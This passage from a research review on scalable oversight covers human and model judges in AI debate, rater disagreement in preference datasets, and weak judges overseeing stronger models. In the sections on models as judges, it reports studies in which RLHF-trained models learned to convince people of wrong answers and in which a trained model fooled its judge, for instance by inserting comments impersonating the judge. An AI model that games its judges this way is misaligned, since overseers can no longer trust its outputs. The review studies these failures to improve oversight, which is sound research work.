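Collecting only one verdict from each person makes the problem worse. Suppose people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so it has a standard deviation of about 50 points, and most of that variation is luck. Even a perfect measure of skill would have a correlation of only 0.2 with a single verdict. If self-rated expertise had a correlation of 0.3 with true skill, its correlation with the verdict would be 0.06. An experiment with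 369 people would detect a relationship this weak about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,200 people.

The result is therefore good evidence that asking people about their experience is a bad way to select judges for this task. It is much weaker evidence on whether some people are better judges than others, because a tested ability might have predicted accuracy better, as numeracy did in the first *Confirmation bias* study.

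Carro and colleagues' data have the same limit. They allow a comparison between people who held true beliefs and people who held false ones, but they don't show whether those who corrected a mistake were good judges or just saw a convincing debate.

### When confidence is informative

The three experiments gave different results on whether more confident verdicts are more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that they were. In their combined data from debate and discussion conditions, 61% of verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those with at least 75% confidence. Raising the cutoff to 85% confidence improved accuracy only to 75% and left 28% of the verdicts.

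In the detective-story experiment, accuracy had no clear relationship with confidence. The 107 people who chose one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. Chance can't easily explain the difference from Carro's result, because a group of that size with a true accuracy of 75% would almost never score below 50%.

The questions probably explain much of this. If people feel confident when the evidence seems to point one way, their confidence should predict accuracy only on questions where the evidence points to the right answer. In *The Missing Briefcase*, 71% of participants accused the wrong person, and many may have had no reason to feel unsure. Manipulation may also have made confidence less informative, since more confident people were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater (p = 0.048).

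Confidence also depends on the protocol. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate condition, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy rose too. A confidence cutoff that works well for debates might therefore let through many mistakes in consultancies.

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* showed a similar pattern. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right and 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, judges' probabilities were less useful than if they had always said 50%. Even after debates, judges who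 reported more than 80% confidence were clearly overconfident.

#### Judges who start out unsure

Debate might be most useful to people who are unsure beforehand, because they are less committed to their first answer. Carro and colleagues split their judges by initial confidence in three ways. Each time, the less confident judges gained only 4 to 5 points more than the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

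The COVID-19 data support the same conclusion more strongly. The table shows initial accuracy calculated from the reported rates at which judges changed their answers.

| Initial confidence | Before debate (calculated) | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 57% | 77% | 56% |
| 40–70% | 56% | 67% | 56% |
| Above 70% | 70% | 71% | 63% |

The least confident judges gained about 20 points in accuracy and the most confident about 1, though the 20-point figure appears to come from only about 30 debates. The most confident judges also started out more accurate, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. When they were wrong, debate changed their minds only a third of the time, compared with about 60% for the least confident judges.

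Neither experiment shows that unconfident people benefit more from debate. A low confidence rating can come from a cautious person or from an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar question, and researchers who wanted to recruit cautious people would need to tell these cases apart. Each COVID-19 judge gave several ratings, so the data could in principle distinguish them, but the published analysis groups sessions by confidence without isolating lasting differences between judges.

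### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of judges do better than individuals. For voting, they took 216 people who had already given individual verdicts, sorted them into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, and counted those verdicts as votes. In confidence-weighted voting, they weighted each vote by how sure the person was.

| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
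|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| Individuals who discussed with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals who discussed with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both 19-point gains from voting are statistically significant, but they measure how much the panels improved after reading the debate, not the benefit of having a panel. Individuals in Carro's combined data were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added only about a point. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer on two more of the 72 panels, which could easily be luck. This weighting would probably not have helped in the detective-story experiment, where the most confident people were no more accurate than anyone else.

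Three independent judges who were each right 61% of the time would reach about 67% by majority vote. The panels scored lower, as one would expect if some questions misled most people, but there were too few panels to be sure.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. Groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. About 5% of people switched from wrong to right and a similar share from right to wrong. Participants' average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%, so the discussion would have looked useful to someone who saw only the confidence ratings.

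Who was on the panel mattered more than how it reached a decision. After the debate, the 36 panels where most members held the true general belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for the 36 panels where most held the false belief. Both groups had improved by about 20 points, but the gap between them was still 42 points, and it was the same with confidence-weighted voting.

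## Differences between raters in human-feedback data

Most of the debate experiments had either many judges or many judgements from each, but not both, so they provide little evidence of how much people differ in lasting ways. Some human-feedback datasets have many raters and many ratings from each. In one, more than a hundred people rated the same 350 conversations, which is enough to separate the effect of a strict rater from the effect of an alarming conversation. But few of the ratings in these datasets can be checked against a correct answer, so when one person calls a reply harmful and another calls it harmless, it is hard to tell whether one of them misread it or they have different values.

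### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is how often two raters give the same answer. In early preference training it was usually between 60% and 80%, as in Stiennon and colleagues' study. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hadn't screened, agreed 77% of the time, so screening people for agreement with the researchers didn't obviously make them agree more with each other. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers. Annotators in *TaP* (2025) compared 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and agreed almost 80% of the time.

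Raw agreement looks high whenever one answer is common. If two people each mark 90% of outputs as safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales. When raters choose between two outputs and pick each about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so the early figures of 63% to 77% correspond to a kappa of only 0.26 to 0.54. Agreement was similarly low in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies by AI assistants and each person agreed with the average of the others at an alpha of 0.32.

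### Three pools with the same agreement

Very different pools of raters can produce the same level of agreement. In all three pools below, two randomly chosen raters agree on 73% of pairwise comparisons.

| Pool | One person asked twice | A hundred people on one item | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see which output is better but slips 16% of the time | same answer 73% of the time | about 84 to 16 | the better output |
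| 84% of people want brief outputs and 16% want detailed ones | always the same answer | 84 to 16, with the same 16 people each time | the larger group's taste |
| 46% of items are clear and the rest are toss-ups | same answer 73% of the time | 100 to 0 or about 50 to 50 | the better output or a coin flip |

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative errors as noise, which researchers can reduce by fixing the task. Other disagreement is information about what people want, and better guidelines would remove it only by requiring the minority to answer like everyone else. A typical preference dataset has only a few ratings per item, and no rater rates the same item twice, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

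### How much of the variation comes from raters

The dataset with 350 conversations is part of DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study disagreement about safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). People had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and 123 raters in the United States then answered 16 safety questions about its last reply in each conversation. The researchers dropped 19 of them for careless work. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

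*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.24 for raters of 350 conversations. About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". With those proportions, an alpha of 0.24 implies that two raters agree about 60% of the time, compared with the 47% expected by chance.

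Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted mixed models to both parts of DICES, with a term for each of 252 raters and each of 1,340 conversations. Their estimates imply that lasting differences between raters account for about 28% of the variance in ratings, nearly as much as the roughly 32% from differences between conversations. The remaining 40% comes from chance and raters' reactions to particular conversations.

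A typical rater would call an average conversation unsafe 17% of the time. This would rise to 45% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and fall to 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates the spread between raters, because it counts a conversation as unsafe if the rater answers "unsafe" to even one question. A rater with a 2% chance of flagging each of 16 questions independently would mark 28% of conversations as unsafe, while a rater with a 4% chance would mark 48%, even though the two would barely differ on any single question.

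#### Demographics

In the DICES dataset, safety ratings differ between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot promises to wait. 70% of Black raters called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Across the dataset, younger raters flagged more conversations as unsafe than older raters did.

In the simplest demographic model, South Asian raters differ from White raters more than any other group does. The two groups' averages differ by about 1.25 times the standard deviation among individual raters, but a randomly chosen South Asian rater would be stricter than a randomly chosen White rater only about 81% of the time. Some of this gap may be a difference between countries, since the second part of DICES recruited raters in India and the model has no term for location.

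Adding demographics to the model barely changed the remaining spread between raters, which should have shrunk if demographics explained most of their differences. The comparison is rough, because 44 raters didn't report their race and the demographic models probably leave them out. Homan and colleagues also report that demographics and the phase of data collection together explain about 28% of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with so little change in the spread. But large individual differences clearly remain within demographic groups.

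A newer dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. 100 Americans rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The study also recorded the raters' demographics and measured their values, empathy and familiarity with AI. These traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

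People's earlier ratings predicted their other ratings far better than their traits did. Given a hundred ratings by one person, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 20 points, compared with 25 when it was given the pool's average ratings instead. People therefore differ in lasting ways. Part of the difference may be only in how they use the scale, since a person who never goes above 70 is easy to predict from examples, whatever their values.

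Demographic effects are somewhat larger for political content. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections, and their ideology had its strongest effect on whether they called a post speculation. The reported association (a Cramér's V of 0.27) means that ideology accounted for about 7% of the variance in that label, compared with about 3% for hate speech.

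These results suggest that balancing a pool of raters by age, sex and race is worthwhile when ratings reflect the raters' values, but leaves most of the variation between raters uncontrolled. Researchers who want comparable groups of raters would do better to have everyone rate some of the same items first.

#### Raters who choose their own items

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has 1,500 participants, who described their background and what they wanted from AI, then talked to language models and rated the replies. Each rating is linked to the participant's anonymous ID. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that these participants came from 75 countries and rated up to four opening replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the slider's numerical values.

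PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the conversations more realistic but makes the raters harder to compare. Someone who asked about abortion and gave low scores might be a harsh rater, or might have asked a question that the models answer badly. DICES and PluriHarms avoid this problem by giving many people the same items, so they are better for measuring how much of the variance in ratings comes from the raters. PRISM is more useful for learning what different people ask for.

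### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in PRISM and PluriHarms where someone had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

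Ghafouri's group classified 25 of 44 contradictions about identical PRISM exchanges as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but have to enter something. They attributed most of the others to preferences that people form on the spot, depending on which consideration comes to mind. Some of the contradictions may also have arisen because participants saw several replies side by side. A greeting could get 100 next to a bad reply and 50 next to a better one, even if the rater's opinion of greetings hadn't changed.

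The group also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This fits the overall figure of 20% only if raters with many pairs were much more consistent than raters with few, or if the median leaves out raters who never contradicted themselves. The 20% figure is probably the better guide to how common inconsistency is.

Removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. A developer who filtered for consistency would therefore also choose stricter raters. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room for inconsistency, even if they are not paying attention.

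Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it with a questionnaire and would have to give raters some items more than once. But repeating items won't identify raters who interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent and still disagree with each other.

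### Experts and crowdworkers on the same outputs

Safety specialists also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, the specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". On the other 4%, it was the reverse. The two figures should be much closer if both groups had the same standard and made random errors, so the crowd's majority apparently had a higher threshold for calling a conversation unsafe.

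The specialists' labels record what a company's policy prohibits, because specialists write the guidelines that raters follow. A member of the public can understand a reply and still not mind it, so the crowd was not necessarily wrong. But a developer who relied on the crowd's majority to enforce the policy would mistakenly clear nearly a third of these conversations.

In other tasks, the gap between experts and laypeople depends on which quality they are judging. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of emotional support from AI systems. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user, but laypeople agreed with the experts' average at only 0.53. On how far a reply endorsed the user's view, the experts agreed with each other at 0.40 and laypeople agreed with them at 0.41. Expertise may add little where experts disagree with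 each other. But with only 60 replies, the experts' true agreement on endorsement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

Crowdworkers also did poorly in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where they coded texts for 14 earlier papers. Their alpha with the other human coders averaged 0.20. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that its own crowdworkers may have lacked domain knowledge or spent too little time on each reply. These explanations call for different remedies, since paying crowdworkers to take longer wouldn't give them domain knowledge.

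### Raters misled about facts

Much of this evidence concerns taste, values or company policy. Knowing how a rater's age or politics affects harm ratings hardly helps predict who will notice a bug in a program. Inattention and self-contradiction also matter when raters judge facts. So does strictness, since a lenient safety rater resembles a trusting judge who accepts most answers. But these effects could be much larger or smaller when there is a right answer, and only a test with an answer key can show whether raters are finding it.

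In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with human-feedback methods on two tasks, the QuALITY reading questions and programming problems. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

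In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell, so approval and correctness can each rise without the other. On the reading questions, the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, so its explanations were unconvincing and people often answered "unsure".

High agreement between raters would not protect against this, since convincing wrong answers can lead them all to make the same mistake. An overseer who could spend hours on each program or run extra tests would presumably catch more errors, so the increases of 24 and 18 points apply to people working under similar limits on time and testing.

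### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

A standard reward model gives each output one score, with no term for the rater. Suppose a health question gets a fluent wrong answer and a plain correct one. Non-specialists make up 80% of the pool and prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time, because it reads better. The other 20% are specialists, who prefer it only 5% of the time. The share of all choices that favour the wrong answer is

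0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%

The reward model fits this by scoring the wrong answer higher by ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28. Training then pushes the language model towards the wrong answer. The specialists reduce the difference in scores, but they would need to make up more than 31% of the pool to reverse it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's knowledge or values. They show that a standard reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, which is each output's average share of wins against the alternatives.

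This can produce a winner that most people don't prefer. Suppose 55% of raters rank a blunt answer first, a careful answer second and a refusal last, while the other 45% rank the careful answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last. Each rater compares all three pairs.

| Output | Wins against blunt | Wins against careful | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
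| Careful answer | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The reward model ranks the careful answer first and predicts that 63% of people prefer it to the blunt one, although only 45% do. If the developer had left out the refusal, the blunt answer would have ranked first. The ranking therefore depends on which outputs the developer included, as well as on who compared them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each output. A wide range means raters probably disagree for some hidden reason, and a developer can then favour outputs that no group strongly dislikes. This seems a sensible way to handle differences in values, but it helps less with disagreements about facts. In the health example, a developer could tell from the range that people disagree, but not that the specialists are right.

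The standard used to judge responses can matter as much as the mix of people judging them. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset whose labels come from GPT-4, not people. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the original labels 73% and 75% of the time. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. UltraFeedback's labels seem to favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety, and a model trained on them would learn to treat that preference as quality.

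### Training and instructing raters

One way to handle raters who apply different standards is to teach them the same one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People watched two short stretches of play and chose the better one. Some had been taught to count the points earned so far, and others to judge how close the play was to the best possible, which favours a vehicle heading for the destination over one that stops to collect a coin. A control group got no such training.

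After either kind of training, people's choices matched the standard they had learned better than the control group's choices did. Choices from people trained on best possible play also produced better reward models than the control group's choices, but choices from people trained to count points did not.

The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and had them judge a spaceship game. The habit of counting points carried over, but judging play against the best possible did not. Participants taught the second method reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult standard and then a new game had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted people's choices, though not reliably in every setting.

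The main training experiment had only 10 people in each condition, each judging 50 pairs, and the significance tests seem to treat the 500 judgements as independent. The reported p-values for the effects of training (below 0.01) may therefore be too low. The participants also knew exactly how the game awarded points, so the experiment tests whether people can apply a standard, not whether they can recognise a correct answer. Training someone to check a medical claim, for example, would mean teaching them medicine, or at least how to look things up.

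Raters still disagree about values when they are given instructions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting human feedback is partly survey research and partly content moderation. Developers select raters, tell them in advance what counts as good behaviour, and filter out or average away the remaining disagreements. The resulting data reflect the developer's rules as much as the raters' preferences. This process is reasonable for enforcing a policy but poor for finding out what the public wants.

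Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, had already urged AI developers to learn from survey researchers, who routinely define the population that their respondents represent. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls well short of survey standards in defining this population, in ensuring that questions measure what they are supposed to measure, and in combining and interpreting the answers. After reviewing OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose judgements a model reflects. Outsiders can rarely examine the data itself, since according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data as of 2026.

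## Language models as stand-in overseers

None of the human experiments assigned overseers their level of skill. Researchers compared people who already differed in accuracy, and such people also differ in knowledge, effort and trust. With a stand-in overseer (a language model in place of a human), researchers can choose a stronger or weaker judge, or deliberately weaken one, while keeping the questions and debates the same. A model also starts each trial with no memory of the last, so it can judge the same item many times under every protocol. Researchers can then estimate overseer-by-item effects, which are rarely practical to measure with people. Models are also cheaper, which makes larger samples practical. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

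### Judges of different ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is an early and broad comparison of four language models as judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and was also the strongest of the judges. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, and omits the image task because only one judge could do it.

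| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | debate better | debate worse |

When debaters had information the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When they had no such advantage, it helped only one judge, of middling ability, and that result is borderline given the number of comparisons. This suggests that a judge must be able enough to follow the arguments but still have something to learn from the debaters. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four models, which differ in more than ability. For example, the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected, perhaps because models prefer their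 own family's writing.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. Kenton's team also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges accepted most of these answers, whether right or wrong. In the equivalent debates, they rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy, as one would expect when they trust an adviser that is usually right.

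Khan and colleagues had earlier tested model judges on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. They found no advantage for debate over answering directly, but reported this only for judges that were the same model as the debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Khan's team showed each debate in only one order, the correct answer always came first. Many model judges favour one position, so a judge that tended to pick the first answer would have seemed skilled in those tests.

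Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared many more models. They rated each model as an overseer and as an opponent on the Elo scale from chess, where the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, using its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In debates about questions from TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The trend was similar on two other question sets and mostly flat on a fourth. But the ratings measure how well a judge does after a debate, so they don't show whether more capable judges gain more from debate or just know more of the answers already.

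The paper also estimates that oversight of a model 400 points stronger than the overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, such as finding a backdoor in a program. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models that each check the next. Debate's higher rate means little, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

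### Critics who know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tries to explain why some judges benefit from debate and others don't. One model answers a programming or logic problem and defends its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge, which sees both the problem and the answer, then labels the answer right or wrong. The baseline has no critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

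| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
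| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only verdicts that were correct. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the unassisted judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so listening to it could not help the judge. These judges also tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. In one case the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the warning after making a table that included a special case the program didn't contain. In a successful debate, the critic gave a small input for which the task was impossible, and the judge worked through it and reversed its verdict.

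The critic's advantage over the judge separates the three successes from the two failures, but an unrelated measure would have a one in ten chance of doing the same, and the researchers considered more than one measure. In the three successes, the judges' final scores were also within 3 points of the critic's, about what they would have scored by copying the critic. The transcripts show judges doing their own checking, though a judge can write out a check that doesn't affect its verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes the result as a capability threshold because the three most capable pairings were the ones that improved. The results from five pairings can't show whether improvement requires a judge above some level of ability or a critic that knows more than the judge.

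The judge's instructions also affect the results. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14 points to 7.3, mainly because the baseline improved. The original prompt had encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject too many correct answers. Researchers can therefore change a judge's tendencies by accident even when they keep the model fixed.

### Judges that a model trains against

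*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest to manipulating overseer skill directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker judge accepted its answer. They did not train the judge, and in some runs they handicapped it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool even the normal judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and it learned to fool the handicapped judge faster. Adding a critic helped. With the handicapped judge, letting the model reply to the critic helped further, raising accuracy on new problems almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the extra reply. The weaker judge therefore gained more from another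 round of debate, the opposite of what one would expect if debate simply amplified ability, although the handicapped judge may still have been above any ability threshold.

In the debates with the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed when the model couldn't reply. The handicap also resembles only some human weaknesses. Switching off a model's reasoning is a bit like hurrying a person, but it is a poor stand-in for someone who has plenty of time and doesn't know the subject. Whether it makes a judge more or less accurate may also depend on the model. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton's team, asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered their accuracy.

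Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the judge more widely. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems against eight judges that answered only yes or no. The table shows seven of these judges with the smaller model. The AUC measures how well the judge initially told right answers from wrong ones. The last column shows how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose during training, from 0% (no increase) to 100% (it accepted all of them).

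| Judge | AUC before training | How far training fooled the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 37% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.76 | 83% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.84 | 67% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 99% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 85% |

Within each family, training fooled the larger judge less. The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The best judge accepted one that added 5, 8 and 28 correctly until the last step, then gave 31 instead of 41. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, the judge tended to be fooled less when initial AUC was higher (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

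Wang tested whether the judge's own ability matters or only its lead over the model in training. Two planned comparisons were evidence against the idea that only the lead matters, because the judge with the larger lead failed sooner, but 12 combinations of judge and model were too few to settle the question. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many problems as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges overseeing more capable models.

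The larger Llama and OLMo-2 judges had nearly the same AUC, yet after training, one was fooled 67% of the time and the other 85%. Screening judges on ordinary answers doesn't fully predict how well they resist answers selected to fool them, and the same could easily be true of people.

### Instilled beliefs and personas

Carro's team used models to test the effects of prior belief as well as ability. Some judges got no special instructions, while others got a system prompt telling them to hold either the true or the false general belief about the topic. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after a debate. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with true beliefs are calculated from the published averages.

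| Judge | No instilled belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |

Among judges without an instilled belief, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's score. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash changed little, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, about the level of guessing.

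When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were assigned a false belief, they became less accurate after reading a debate in which one side told the truth, whereas people who really held the belief became more accurate. The models may have kept to the false belief because of the prompt, which told them to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps to its role is following instructions, so its behavior is a poor guide to how it would treat evidence against something it had learned in training.

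Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. It lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 75% when it judged with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% when it judged with the false one. Averaged over both beliefs, neither protocol changed the model's accuracy significantly, so an experiment that didn't separate results by belief would not have detected these effects.

#### Personas copied from real judges

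*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave GPT-4o personas based on the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of its human participants. After debates, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%.

The paper presents the higher score as an advantage of persona judges, and it may be one for a developer who only wants accurate verdicts. But it is a failure for someone who wants to simulate people, since a faithful copy of the human pool should have scored about 70%. It isn't clear why giving a model a description of an ordinary person, sometimes one who doubts vaccines, should make it better at judging medical claims.

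In debates, personas didn't make the model's individual verdicts more human either. Persona judges agreed with the people they imitated 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o without a persona agreed with them 67.9% of the time. Humans were right 70.1% of the time, persona judges 78.5%, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. If their errors were unrelated, humans would agree by chance with persona judges on 61% of two-option questions and with GPT-4o without a persona on 58%. If accuracy on the matched claims was typical, personas reduced agreement from 10 points above chance to about 5. In consultancies, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

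### Panels of models

Carro's team also had models discuss their verdicts in panels where a narrow majority held either the true or the false belief. Diverse panels of seven improved from 58% to 64% during the discussion (p = 0.006). Uniform panels of seven, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, went from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. The difference between these changes was highly significant. Panels of three showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't significant.

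Copies of one model tended to follow the majority. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in. In uniform panels of seven, minority judges who held the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%.

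This is encouraging for mixed juries, but the diverse panels differed from the uniform ones both in using five different models and in having demographic personas, so it is unclear which of these helped. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model tested in uniform panels. Some of the others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, abandoned a false belief more readily, so a uniform panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have improved too.

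### How well models stand in for people

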